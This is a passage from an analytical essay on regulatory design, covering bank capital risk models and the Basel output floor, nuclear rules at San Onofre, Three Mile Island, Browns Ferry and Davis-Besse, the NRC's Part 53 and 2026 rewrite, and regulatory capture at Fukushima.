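Some of this underestimation of risk may be innocent. If several banks compete to lend to a company, the bank whose model gives the lowest estimate of the company's risk may offer the best terms and win the loan. Its loan book then fills with borrowers whose risk its model underestimates, even though nobody has tampered with the model. Behn and colleagues cannot rule this out, and they do not accuse the banks of fraud. The explanation makes little difference to the banks' safety, since they hold too little capital either way.

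Supervisors could reject a model or demand changes, but their approval did not prevent this. They had hundreds of models to check and looked at them one at a time, so each check drew on fewer defaults than the whole register contained. They also did not see the interest rates. Behn and colleagues doubt that models written by supervisors would solve the problem, because banks would adapt their lending to those models too.

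### A floor under the models

In 2017 the Basel Committee, which writes the international bank rules, agreed on a cruder remedy called the output floor. A bank may still use its own models, but its total risk-weighted assets may not fall below 72.5% of the total under the standard weights. If the standard weights require 8 of capital for 100 of company loans, the floor is 72.5% of 8, or 5.8.

For the safest quarter of the German loans, a floor of 5.8 would have been close to the 6.1 that actual defaults implied, and about three times what the banks' predictions gave. But the floor applies to a bank's total, not to each group of loans. A bank with equal amounts in all four groups and no collateral would have an average requirement of 6.5 based on its predictions, and 9.4 based on actual defaults. Because 6.5 is already above 5.8, the floor would not change its requirement. The floor limits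 how far a bank can understate its total requirement, but a bank that underestimates its risk can still pass if it holds enough loans that even its own model rates as risky.

Banks lobbied hard against the floor. The most serious objection is that it penalises safe lending. Once a bank is at the floor, it saves no capital by lending to a safe company instead of a risky one, so the main fault of the old flat weights returns. European banks also object that the standard weight for a company without an outside credit rating is usually 100%, however sound the company is. Only 0.1% of the companies in the German data had a rating. These drawbacks are real, but they have to be weighed against how far banks underestimated defaults on the loans they considered safest. The average predicted default rate for those loans was 0.06%, and the actual rate was 0.53%, almost nine times as high.

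EU law has been phasing in the floor since January 2025. It began at 50%, is 55% in 2026 and is due to reach 72.5% in 2030. Until the end of 2032, banks may also use a weight of 65% in the floor calculation for unrated companies whose probability of default they estimate at 0.5% or less. This concession relies on the banks' own estimates, and Behn and colleagues found the largest errors at the low end of the scale.

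The United States has had a stricter floor for longer. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a large bank cannot use its own models to get its capital requirement below the one that applies to banks generally. In 2023 regulators proposed to stop large banks from using their own models for credit risk. Banks fought the proposal, which would also have raised capital requirements in other ways, and the regulators did not adopt it in that form.

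### San Onofre's steam generators

Nuclear operators also make some of the judgements on which their own regulation depends. They change pumps, valves and software all the time, and the NRC could not review every change beforehand. Section 50.59 of its regulations lets an operator make a change without prior approval unless the change meets any of a list of criteria, such as causing a more than minimal increase in the frequency of an accident that the plant's safety analysis covers. In that case the operator needs a licence amendment, and NRC staff must review the change first. The operator decides whether a change meets the criteria, and inspectors may check that decision later.

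Southern California Edison used this procedure to replace the steam generators at its San Onofre plant. Steam generators are heat exchangers in which radioactive water from the reactor flows through thousands of thin tubes. After a minor radiation leak in January 2012, hundreds of tubes in the nearly new generators turned out to have unusual damage, KPBS, San Diego's public broadcaster, reported. The NRC blamed vibration caused by design changes, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC overlooked San Onofre steam generator problem*. Edison closed the plant for good in 2013, before the NRC finished reviewing a possible restart.

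The fault lay in the design. According to an inspection report by the NRC (2013), the manufacturer, Mitsubishi, relied on a computer model of the flow of water and steam. Edison's staff questioned the model's results many times but eventually accepted the design. Mitsubishi's outside consultants also raised concerns, some of which it did not rigorously evaluate. The tubes then wore out rapidly, in a way nobody had seen before in this type of steam generator.

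Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, argued in a June 2012 petition to the NRC that Edison had broken section 50.59 by going ahead without an amendment. The NRC's inspector general examined the question in *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014). NRC inspectors had reviewed Edison's evaluation in 2009 and agreed that Edison needed no amendment, but they had missed shortcomings in the evaluation. The inspector general concluded that there was "no assurance that NRC reached the correct conclusion", as quoted in The Hill's *Nuke regulator faulted for California plant oversight*. A former deputy head of the NRC's regional office told the investigators that Edison should have requested an amendment and, according to the trade publication Utility Dive, thought a review might have uncovered the flaw.

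"No assurance" that a decision was correct is weaker than a finding that it was wrong, and Edison arguably followed the rule properly. According to the company's account in Electricity Forum's *Southern California Edison receives nuclear inspection report*, an NRC inspection after the leak found that Edison had reviewed the design changes appropriately under section 50.59, and that such changes were common in replacement generators. The procedure also depends on what the operator can foresee. If Edison believed a model that showed no unusual vibration, it could honestly conclude that the new generators would not make an accident more likely.

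An NRC review might not have helped. The staff would have had to distrust a computer model that Edison and Mitsubishi had kept using despite repeated warnings. They might have done so, since they had no contract or delivery date to meet, but they might also have accepted the model's results.

San Onofre is therefore a much weaker example of evasion than the conduits or Repo 105. Edison gained nothing from the faulty generators and lost the plant. But the case shows that a company's mistake about its equipment can also remove the outside check on that mistake. The NRC responded by trying to improve the judgements people make under the rule. Its *Continuing to Learn the Lessons of San Onofre* (2015) announced work on clearer guidance about section 50.59 and more training for the staff who review operators' evaluations.

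### What an anti-avoidance principle can repair

Lawmakers can back up a precise rule with a principle against avoiding it. A typical version, familiar from tax law, lets officials apply the rule as though an arrangement did not exist if its main purpose was to escape the rule and it changed little else.

Such a principle could have dealt with conduits and Repo 105. An official could have asked who would bear the losses on a conduit's assets, found that it was the bank, and required capital equal to 8 percent of the loans. Repo 105 would have been even easier to deal with, because Lehman paid more for the loan than it had to. The principle is much less useful against biased risk models. A bank that uses an approved model has made no artificial deal for officials to ignore, and its estimate for any one borrower may be defensible even if its estimates are too low on average. The principle would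 probably have made no difference at San Onofre, since Edison may simply have been wrong.

Even a good principle can turn into a rule that companies can get round. The chairman of the accounting board explained that under its 2003 directive on conduits, if a bank had the "risk and reward" of an operation, the operation belonged on its books. But the directive turned this idea into a test based on expected losses, and banks passed the test by selling notes worth a tiny part of the assets. Banks also asked for more guidance on how to apply it. Companies have good reasons to want to know where the line is, but a company that knows exactly where it is can stop just short of it. Regulators who add a detailed rule to close each gap make the rulebook longer and may open new gaps.

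If officials keep the principle vague, companies lose some of the certainty that makes rules valuable. Suppose an avoidance scheme would save a bank $4 million. Officials catch one scheme in four and fine the bank $20 million when they do. The expected fine is $5 million, so the scheme is not worth trying. Now suppose the bank is also considering an honest deal that is worth $1 million but looks similar, and officials would mistake one such deal in ten for avoidance. The expected fine is $2 million, so the bank gives up the honest deal too.

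The regulator could cancel the saving without imposing a fine. The honest deal would then go ahead, since the bank would still gain $900,000 on average. But the scheme would also be worth trying, because it would succeed three times in four and bring in an average of $3 million.

A regulator can restore some certainty by letting companies ask for a ruling before they act. Each request takes up officials' time, as requests for exemptions from the pilots' age limit would have done, and the company has to wait for an answer. Publishing the rulings lets other companies learn from them and can prevent suspicions of favouritism, but it also shows those companies how far they can go without breaking the rule.

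## How detailed rules miss unforeseen hazards

An operator can follow the rules in good faith and still have a serious accident if the people who wrote the rules were worried about a different kind of accident. The best-known example is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania.

### Three Mile Island

Before 1979, American reactor regulation concentrated on the sudden break of a large cooling pipe. Such a break would drain the reactor too fast for anyone to respond, so the rules required automatic pumps powerful enough to replace the water. Engineers assumed that a plant able to handle the largest leak could also handle any smaller one.

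On March 28, 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant stopped. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened as it should have to let out steam, but then stuck open, which had the same effect as a small leak. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, so the operators thought it was shut. The emergency pumps started automatically. But the operators judged how much water was in the reactor by the level in a connected tank. That level was high because steam in the reactor was pushing water into the tank. The operators had learned in training never to let the tank fill up, so they cut back the pumps. The valve stayed open for more than two hours, and about half the core melted, although little radiation escaped.

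*The Need for Change* (1979), the report of the presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny, concluded that the Three Mile Island accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling pumps running. Machines handle the response to a large break in a reactor's cooling system. A small break develops slowly and gives operators time to misread it, yet the rules had hardly considered what operators would do.

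The commission also explained why reviewers had paid little attention to the valve. Applicants had to analyse accidents that began with a single failure, but not accidents involving two independent failures at once. The NRC's design review concentrated on equipment labelled "safety-related". The relief valve lacked this label because a second valve behind it could stop a leak, and the second valve lacked it because the relief valve was in front. The operators' training met the NRC's standard, and the plant's candidates had scored above the national average in the licensing examinations.

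The commission thought the industry and the NRC had come to treat compliance as the same thing as safety: "The satisfaction of regulatory requirements is equated with safety." The rules had become so long and complex that companies and officials put immense effort into checking compliance, which the commission thought could make plants less safe.

Someone had violated the plant's licence by leaving two valves closed, which cut off the backup water supply to the steam generators for eight minutes. The commission found that this added to the confusion but did not significantly change the outcome.

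Judgement had failed too. In 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio, and the operators had also cut back the pumps. The reactor was at low power, and they found the open valve in about 20 minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, urged the company to send its customers new instructions. No rule prevented the company from doing so, but it had not sent them by the time of the accident at Three Mile Island.

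### Fire rules after Browns Ferry

The NRC responded to one missed hazard by writing a much more detailed rule. In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to electrical cables. The fire burned for about seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Fire Protection for Nuclear Power Plants*, 628 of them were important to safety, and operators had to make emergency repairs to shut the reactor down safely.

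The regulations in force set out a principle that plants had to minimise the probability and effects of fires, but did not explain how to judge whether they had. In practice, officials accepted a plant if it met the fire-protection industry's general standards and satisfied its insurer, according to *Nuclear Safety* (2008), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The resulting requirements were much like those for a coal-fired power station. A coal plant that loses its control cables can stop burning coal, but a reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down and needs working pumps to remove it. Backup pumps are little use if one fire can destroy both their cables and those of the main pumps.

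In 1980 the NRC issued Appendix R, which required plants to protect one set of shutdown equipment in one of three ways:

- more than 20 feet of horizontal separation from the other set, with nothing combustible in between, plus fire detectors and automatic sprinklers or similar equipment;
- a barrier that could withstand fire for three hours;
- a barrier that could withstand fire for one hour, plus detectors and automatic suppression.

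An inspector could check the first option with a tape measure. But Appendix R applied to plants already running before 1979, and many of them had cables that were hard to move. The NRC put similar conditions into the licences of newer plants. An owner could ask for an exemption by showing that other features made the plant equally safe. By 2001 the NRC had granted more than 900 exemptions, or nearly nine for each of the country's 104 reactors. So officials were again judging plants one by one, as they would have under a principle, but the exemption process required more paperwork.

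Many exemptions let workers do tasks by hand, such as turning a valve or stopping a pump, that equipment would have done automatically if its cables had been protected. One site relied on 584 of these manual actions, which the NRC had approved in 15 exemptions. At another, workers would have had to complete more than 20 actions within 25 minutes of a fire. Some plants also used manual actions that the NRC had approved only verbally or only for other plants.

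In the late 1990s the NRC examined 169 exemptions at 13 reactors and found that only five might significantly affect risk, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2012). This suggests that the officials who granted the exemptions had mostly judged well and that the rule was often stricter than safety required. The NRC could not extend the finding to the other 90 reactors, although its staff expected the combined risk there to be small.

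The rule also depended on laboratory tests of the barriers. Many plants wrapped their cables in Thermo-Lag, a material that had passed its manufacturer's tests but failed later ones. In 1992 the NRC's inspector general found that the agency and plant owners had accepted test results that later proved falsified. Small-scale tests in 1993 raised doubts about another common wrap, Hemyc, but the NRC took more than ten years to finish full tests and tell plants to correct the problem. In the meantime, a plant could install the wrap as required and still lack the protection the rule was meant to ensure.

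Appendix R missed a hazard. When fire melts the insulation on cables, the wires can touch and send false signals, which might open a valve or start a pump. The NRC had let plants plan for these signals one at a time. In 2001 the industry's own tests showed that several could occur at once or in quick succession, perhaps too fast for workers to correct by hand. Plant owners replied that the tests used worst-case conditions, that the NRC had licensed their plants on the old assumption, and that they could not meet the new demand. Like the single-failure analyses before Three Mile Island, the old approach had kept the safety analysis manageable by leaving out combinations of faults. The NRC later issued new guidance, with a deadline of November 2012 for plants that stayed under the old rules.

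### The optional risk-based route

In 2004 the NRC gave plants an alternative based on NFPA 805, a National Fire Protection Association standard. A plant that chooses it uses fire models and probabilistic risk assessment to work out where a fire would do the most harm, and concentrates its protection there instead of applying the same distances everywhere.

NRC officials gave GAO an example of the difference. In 2008, a plant under the old rules found that two safety systems were 17½ feet apart instead of the required 20. Officials thought the problem was minor or possibly non-existent, but the owner had to apply for an exemption, which the NRC approved eight months later. One exemption could cost tens of thousands of dollars. Under NFPA 805, the plant could have used an engineering analysis to show that the missing 2½ feet mattered little.

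But the analysis was expensive. Early estimates ran from several hundred thousand dollars to a few million per plant. The owner of one of the two pilot plants expected to spend $5–10 million but spent $20 million, partly because the plant needed more physical changes than planned. NRC officials believed that many owners did not know exactly where important cables ran. The owner of the plant with the missing 2½ feet could have obtained hundreds of exemptions for $20 million, so owners of plants with only a few departures from Appendix R had little reason to switch.

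The studies produced useful information. One plant concluded that it did not need the manual actions it had planned in 70 areas. Another was building a separate control facility from which operators could shut down the reactors if a fire damaged the main circuits. Some owners complained that there were too few real fires to support realistic estimates and that the NRC's guidance filled the gap with worst-case assumptions that could misdirect spending, but the NRC disagreed.

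The NRC kept the new route voluntary, partly because making it mandatory would have required the agency to show a substantial gain in safety, under a rule that limits new demands on existing plants. In May 2008 owners of 46 reactors said they would switch. The NRC has since approved 27 programmes under NFPA 805 and expects no more applications.

According to NRC officials, no fire threatened an American reactor's ability to shut down safely between the Browns Ferry fire and 2012. That record counts in favour of Appendix R, despite its exemptions and faulty wraps, but less than it might seem to, because serious fires near critical cables are rare under any rule. Plants reported 125 fires between 1995 and 2007, most of them either in areas that did not affect shutdown or while the reactor was already off for refuelling.

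### Reactors without water

Appendix R fitted some older plants badly, even though it was written for reactors of their kind. Most detailed American reactor rules assume that ordinary water cools the core. The rule on emergency cooling, for example, limits the temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel to 2,200°F. Even a water-cooled plant needed an exemption to use tubes made from a zirconium alloy that the rule did not name.

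In some molten-salt reactors, the fuel is dissolved in the liquid that cools the reactor, so there are no fuel tubes to which a temperature limit could apply. A sodium-cooled reactor has fuel tubes, but it runs at close to atmospheric pressure, so a broken pipe would not release a violent burst of steam. However, sodium burns in air and reacts with water, and people writing rules for water-cooled reactors have little reason to mention either danger. A developer could therefore spend months getting exemptions from irrelevant requirements, and officials would still have to work out which new ones the design needed.

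The NRC's new licensing framework, Part 53, is meant to solve this problem. Congress asked for it in 2019, and the NRC finished it in March 2026. The NRC (2026) says developers will no longer need exemptions from requirements based on water-cooled reactors, and will be able to complete licensing in stages and adjust security to the hazard. The older frameworks, Parts 50 and 52, remain available.

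Under Part 53, an applicant identifies the accidents and other events that matter for its own design and defines what each safety feature must do in them. It must then show that the features will work, through a combination of analysis, test programmes, prototypes and operating experience. In a sodium-cooled reactor, one such feature could be a system that detects and contains a sodium fire. The applicant has more say over what the review covers, so the NRC depends more on its staff to notice an accident the applicant has left out.

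Some companies had called earlier drafts of Part 53 too rigid, and some had called them unusable. Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) reports that the agency changed its proposals on natural hazards and health objectives and widened the choice of methods for estimating risk. An NRC official expected design approvals to take 18 months or less and thought application costs could fall by half or more. A 2023 NRC draft analysis had estimated the net savings for one applicant, including the agency's own costs, at $53.6–68.2 million. These are forecasts, and the pilot plants under NFPA 805 are a reason for caution about the cost of a flexible, analysis-based route.

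Part 53 may also become more detailed in practice than it looks. The NRC planned to publish nine guidance documents with it and more later. Applicants do not have to follow the guidance, but a company that wants quick approval will usually choose a method the agency has already accepted.

### The rest of the rewrite

In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. The NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* lists deadlines of nine months for proposed rules and 18 months, or November 23, 2026, for final rules.

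The largest proposal, which is 553 pages long (Patel, 2026), came out on July 1, more than four months late. According to the NRC (2026), it would let builders start some site work earlier, focus construction oversight on the systems that matter most for safety, allow emergency planning zones to vary with the design, and lengthen licence renewals. It would also direct safety requirements towards "credible, risk-significant scenarios". A second broad proposal followed in September, and both were apparently still pending when the deadline passed.

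The changes that the NRC had made final by early December, apart from Part 53, mostly concern procedure:

- **Test data.** Developers can use evidence from reactors that the Energy Department or the War Department has already authorised and tested. The NRC received 136 comments on this rule, Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports.
- **Hearings.** A contested hearing will start once the agency accepts that there is an issue to argue about, instead of after the staff's technical review. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) says that most cases should take about a year, where they often used to take several. The standards for getting a licence stay the same.
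- **Housekeeping.** Earlier rules dealt with matters such as the agency's internal procedures and freedom-of-information requests.

In November the NRC also issued a rule that narrows the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent group of experts that Congress created to advise the agency on reactor hazards. The committee will concentrate on issues significant to safety, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supports the rule, which takes effect 75 days after publication unless the NRC receives significant adverse comments.

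Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, argues that the old rules were written when engineers knew less and had weaker tools for analysing safety. He says the July proposal removes "rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". The fire exemptions support part of this argument, since most of those the NRC examined had little effect on risk.

Critics doubt that anyone knows enough about the new designs to relax the rules safely. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, argued in *"Advanced" Isn't Always Better* (2021) that some of the designs could be more dangerous than today's reactors, and that the NRC should require prototype tests before licensing them for commercial use. He also warned that Order 14300 would weaken the NRC's independence.

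The rule on test data partly meets Lyman's demand for prototypes. But under the order, the NRC should look only at risks from the new commercial use and not revisit those the other department has already addressed. If that department overlooked a hazard, the NRC might not look for it either. The final rule reduces this danger by requiring applicants to show that they meet the NRC's own requirements and to explain any difference in design, site or hazards.

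Narrowing the advisory committee's work is harder to defend. Two years before the Three Mile Island accident, committee member Jesse Ebersole asked whether a small leak could mislead operators about the water level. His question did not prevent the accident, because no one passed the concern on to the operators who needed it. But he raised it during the review of a proposed water-cooled plant in Oregon, a fairly conventional design that might not count as "truly novel or noteworthy" today. The July proposal's focus on "credible" scenarios carries a similar risk, since before 1979 few people in the industry thought a small leak deserved much study.

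### Simple and complex rules for banks

Bank regulators responded to missed risks by adding detail to their rules. A large bank sorted its assets into about seven risk categories under the first Basel Accord, but could have more than 200,000 under the second, and working out its capital ratio could then take over 200 million calculations. In *The Dog and the Frisbee* (2012), Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England argued that regulators should have simplified the rules instead. They gave the example of a dog, which catches a frisbee by running so that its angle of gaze stays roughly constant, without solving equations for wind and spin.

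Haldane and Madouros compared the risk-weighted ratio with the leverage ratio, which is capital divided by total assets, without weights. (This is roughly Lehman's leverage figure turned upside down, so a higher number is safer.) Two invented banks show how the measures can disagree:

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Highly rated mortgage securities (weight 20%) | 80 | 20 |
| Company loans (weight 100%) | 20 | 80 |
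| Capital | 4 | 7 |
| Risk-weighted assets | 36 | 84 |
| Risk-weighted ratio | 11.1% | 8.3% |
| Leverage ratio | 4% | 7% |

Bank A looks safer on the first measure and Bank B on the second. If the securities lose 6% of their value, Bank A loses 4.8 and fails, while Bank B loses only 1.2. The risk weights understated the risk of the securities that caused these losses.

Haldane and Madouros studied about 100 large banks worldwide with assets of more than $100 billion at the end of 2006, counting those that needed government rescues as failures. The banks that failed in the crisis had significantly lower leverage ratios beforehand than the survivors, but the risk-weighted capital ratio did not reliably distinguish the two groups. Haldane and Madouros blame the risk-weighted ratio's poor performance partly on overfitting. A formula with thousands of parameters can fit past losses closely by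 matching chance patterns in the data, and then predict new losses badly. Large banks fail so rarely that regulators have little data for correcting the formula.

The sample, however, covers a single crisis, centred on assets with low risk weights. In the invented example, if the company loans lose 10% and the securities hold their value, Bank B loses 8 and fails, while Bank A survives. In *Capital Ratios as Predictors of Bank Failure*, Estrella, Park and Peristiani (2000) studied American banks in an earlier wave of failures. They found that the simple ratio predicted failure about as well as the risk-weighted one over the next year or two, but less well over longer periods. This makes it hard to conclude that simple measures are better in general, although the added complexity seems to have brought little benefit.

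A measure can also predict well because few people have had a reason to manipulate it. Many banks in the 2006 sample, especially in Europe, had to meet a risk-weighted minimum but no leverage minimum. Once the leverage ratio becomes the binding rule, a bank can keep the same total assets and make them riskier. If Bank A replaces its securities with company loans, its leverage ratio stays at 4%, while its risk-weighted ratio falls from 11.1% to 4%. A bank can also move assets out of the total, as Lehman did with Repo 105 to improve this kind of simple ratio. Assets held in off-balance-sheet conduits counted toward neither ratio.

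The third Basel Accord therefore combines risk-weighted capital requirements with a minimum leverage ratio of 3%. *The Leverage Ratio, Risk-Taking and Bank Stability* (Acosta-Smith, Grill and Lang, 2017) found that European banks with low leverage ratios took somewhat more risk in response, but that the extra capital more than offset it. The leverage ratio caused a different problem in the pandemic, a crisis nobody had planned for. Banks filled up with government bonds and central-bank deposits, and because the ratio ignores risk, it discouraged them from holding these assets even though they were the safest available. In April 2020, the Federal Reserve therefore left both out of large banks' leverage calculation for a year.

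## How regulators with the power to act came to wait

Officials can limit the harm from a rule that misses a hazard if they notice the hazard and step in, but they have sometimes waited even when they had the power and good reasons to act. The NRC waited in 2001 at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where a valve had stuck open in 1977.

### A shutdown order that the NRC never issued

The Davis-Besse reactor vessel had a steel lid 18 feet across and 6 inches thick. Sixty-nine tubes called nozzles passed through the lid, most of them for the rods that control the reaction. The cooling water inside the vessel contained boric acid, which does little harm as a dry powder but can eat through ordinary steel when wet.

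In spring 2001, the owner of the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around some of the plant's nozzles. Such a crack could break a nozzle off and let cooling water escape through the hole. In August the NRC sent the owners of the reactors most at risk a bulletin, a notice that requires a reply but not an inspection. The NRC asked them to inspect their nozzles by December 31 or explain why they could safely wait.

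Inspecting the nozzles at Davis-Besse meant shutting down the reactor. FirstEnergy, the plant's owner, wanted to wait until the reactor stopped for refuelling at the end of March 2002. NRC staff disagreed and drafted an order to shut the plant down by December 31. Travers, the agency's most senior staff official, sent the draft to the five commissioners on November 21 in *Issuance of Order Regarding Response to Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) Bulletin 2001-01* (2001). Babcock & Wilcox had designed Davis-Besse and six other plants, and the owners of those six had all found leaking, cracked nozzles. FirstEnergy had looked at 65 of its 69 nozzles in 1996, 50 in 1998 and 45 in 2000, because boric acid deposits hid the rest. It had never inspected four of the nozzles.

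The NRC dropped the order about a week later. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) describes how officials told FirstEnergy that the order was with the commissioners and asked whether the company could do anything to make it unnecessary. FirstEnergy offered to close the plant by February 16, run the reactor 7°F cooler until then, and assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle failed. One NRC official called these measures "window dressing", since a slightly cooler reactor would hardly slow a crack in seven weeks. Staff thought the operator would reduce the risk, but they learned after the agreement that the operator would also have other duties.

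In March 2002, with the plant shut, FirstEnergy found three cracked nozzles and a cavity the size of a pineapple in the lid. Acid had eaten through the full thickness of the steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than a third of an inch thick had kept the water in. The lining was never meant to hold the pressure, and it was bulging and cracked. If it had burst and the backup systems had failed too, the core would probably have melted. The NRC later estimated, with large uncertainties, that the lid could have lasted another 2 to 13 months. The two-year closure cost FirstEnergy about $640 million.

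### The risk estimate and its limits

The NRC had no specific guidance for deciding whether to close a plant that might be dangerous, so its staff borrowed the guidance for changes to a licence. Under its five principles, the plant must comply with the regulations, keep several layers of protection, keep adequate safety margins, add little risk, and monitor the effects of the change. In September 2001 staff thought that Davis-Besse met only the first principle, and by late November they doubted that too. But the guidance did not explain how to weigh the principles against each other or what to do if a plant failed some of them.

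The principle about risk came with numbers. NRC staff estimated the frequency of a nozzle breaking off at 0.02 per year, and the chance that the core would then be damaged at 0.0027. The added frequency of core damage was therefore

0.02 × 0.0027 = 0.000054 per year,

or about once in 18,500 years. Under the guidance, the NRC would generally refuse a licence change that added 0.00001 per year or more. The estimate was more than five times that limit, and roughly equal to the plant's entire normal risk of core damage.

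NRC (2004) disputes this comparison because the plant was going to run for only about seven more weeks, or 0.13 of a year. Averaged over a whole year, the added frequency was about 0.000005, which the agency considered acceptable. Three engineering professors who reviewed the decision for GAO rejected this method. They compared it to driving at 100 miles per hour a tenth of the time, leaving the car in the garage otherwise, and claiming an average speed of 10 miles per hour.

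Seven weeks of a given danger carry less risk than a year of it, but the NRC also had guidance for short periods, written for plants that run temporarily with equipment out of service. It suggested limiting the added probability of core damage to 0.0000005. Even the NRC's rounded figure for the seven weeks was ten times that limit.

The estimate was also much less reliable than the arithmetic makes it look. FirstEnergy had put the frequency of a nozzle breaking off at only 0.00258 per year, which would have kept the plant under the main limit. NRC staff trusted the company's past inspections less than the company did and raised the figure to 0.034, then lowered it to 0.02 as a "best estimate". They did not calculate a margin of error. FirstEnergy's analysis had left out the four nozzles at the centre of the lid because it considered them unlikely to crack, but three of them were later found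 to be cracked all the way through.

Neither calculation included corrosion. The professors concluded that a proper analysis would have clearly supported a prompt shutdown. That conclusion relies partly on knowing about the cavity, but even the NRC's incomplete estimate exceeded the agency's limit.

### Rules that needed proof

The decision to accept February 16 came out of a meeting on November 28. According to GAO, Brian Sheron, the manager in charge, asked the staff whether they could accept that date, and three objected. He then asked whether anyone thought the plant was unsafe to run until then, and nobody did. The second question moved the burden of proof from showing that the plant was safe to showing that it was unsafe. An engineer who did not know the condition of the nozzles could not vouch for the plant but also had no grounds to call it unsafe.

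Davis-Besse's licence contained a strict rule that could have settled the matter, but NRC managers thought they could not enforce it without direct evidence of a leak. The rule allowed no leakage through the reactor vessel or its nozzles, and gave the owner 36 hours to shut down after finding any. FirstEnergy's own analyses suggested that between one and nine nozzles were leaking, but the only way to get direct evidence was to shut down the reactor and look. The managers could still have issued the draft order, which was based on the potential hazard instead of a proven leak.

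Inspectors also took false comfort from another rule, which allowed the reactor to lose up to 1 gallon of water a minute from unidentified sources. After repairs in 1999 it was losing 0.15 to 0.25 gallons a minute, up from about 0.06 a few years earlier. They did not pursue the increase because the leak rate was still well below the limit. FirstEnergy later calculated that the nozzle beside the cavity had leaked about 0.025 gallons a minute, a fortieth of what the rule allowed.

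There were other signs. Between late 1998 and May 2001, workers had to clean boric acid off the building's air coolers 28 times, a job they had seldom needed to do before. Acid clogged the radiation monitors hundreds of times, and their filters collected rust. In 2000 a FirstEnergy official reportedly showed one of the NRC's resident inspectors photographs of rust-coloured deposits on the lid. The inspector did not remember the photographs, but told GAO he would not have considered them significant.

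The plant's good reputation made these signs easier to ignore. The NRC considered FirstEnergy a good performer and graded the plant green throughout, so the plant received fewer inspections and less attention at regional meetings. The regional office was also short-staffed and busy with plants it thought were worse. In 2000 the NRC dropped its procedure for inspecting boric acid controls because inspectors had rarely found time to use it.

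Most of the staff involved believed that leaking water would flash into steam and leave only dry powder. According to *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, the NRC and the industry had considered in 1993 whether a vessel lid could seriously corrode, but thought it unlikely because someone would notice the leak first. French regulators took nozzle cracks more seriously and required thorough inspections at every refuelling. Plant owners there found it cheaper to replace the lids. The rule worked without anyone having to suspect a particular plant.

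### The argument over the owner's costs

In December 2002 the NRC's inspector general concluded that the delay was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy. He also found that the agency had, in effect, demanded absolute proof of danger before it would close a plant.

In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, Meserve (2003), the NRC's chairman, replied for the whole Commission. He accepted part of one finding and called the other four "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". He wrote that the bulletin had always allowed owners to justify a later date, and that the expert staff had agreed unanimously that there was no significant safety concern. The cracks turned out to be the size and type the staff had predicted. He thought it unfair to judge the decision by the cavity, because nobody had known about it.

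Meserve was right about the cracks, and the NRC points out that a December shutdown would have revealed the same cavity. The delay added seven weeks to corrosion that had gone unnoticed for at least four years, so the missed signs mattered more than the dropped order. But the unanimous agreement is weaker evidence than Meserve suggests, because three people had objected until Sheron reworded the question. NIRS, an anti-nuclear group, argues that considerably more deliberation had gone into the earlier decision to close the plant.

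The records do not show whether money decided the matter. GAO found nothing in them to support or refute the inspector general's conclusion, partly because the NRC had not documented the key meeting and took a year to explain its decision in writing. Some concern for costs was official policy, since one of the agency's goals was to reduce unnecessary burdens on companies. Several staff members also described pressure from the industry, Congress and the commissioners to keep plants running. In 28 years the NRC had ordered only one operating plant to shut down, after finding control-room workers asleep in 1987.

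FirstEnergy had also misled the agency. In a 2006 agreement to avoid prosecution, the company admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC, according to the Justice Department's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006). They had been trying to persuade the NRC that the plant was safe to run past December 31, as Good Jobs First explains in its database entry on the company. FirstEnergy agreed to pay $28 million, on top of an earlier $5.45 million penalty that was itself an industry record, the Toledo Blade's *FirstEnergy to pay $28 million fine for lying* (2006) reported. An NRC official said in Ideastream's *Regulating the NRC* (2002) that the agency would have closed the plant at once if it had known about the hole.

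GAO recommended that the NRC write guidance for shutdown decisions, covering which factors to consider, how to weigh them and how good the evidence must be. The NRC refused, arguing that its rules already covered the vast majority of situations and that senior managers had to judge the rare cases that no rule fitted. This is a fair defence of discretion, but GAO was not asking for a formula. Requiring managers to write down their reasons before deciding would have left them just as free to decide, but forced them to explain why a risk above the limit was acceptable.

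### Fukushima and capture

Capture means that a regulator's judgement comes to serve the industry it regulates. In the earlier model of a fallible official, honest mistakes are random and capture is a consistent bias, so a single bad decision can rarely show which it was. Davis-Besse is ambiguous because the NRC's assumption about dry powder was a technical mistake that eventually cost the owner a great deal, but the burden of proof moved in the owner's favour. Better evidence of capture would be a long series of decisions that all favour the industry, especially if officials knew of the danger.

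A commission of Japan's parliament found such a pattern after the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut off the plant's outside power, and a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded most of its backup generators. Three reactors melted down. In its July 2012 report, the commission, chaired by Kiyoshi Kurokawa, blamed the accident on "collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO", the company that ran the plant.

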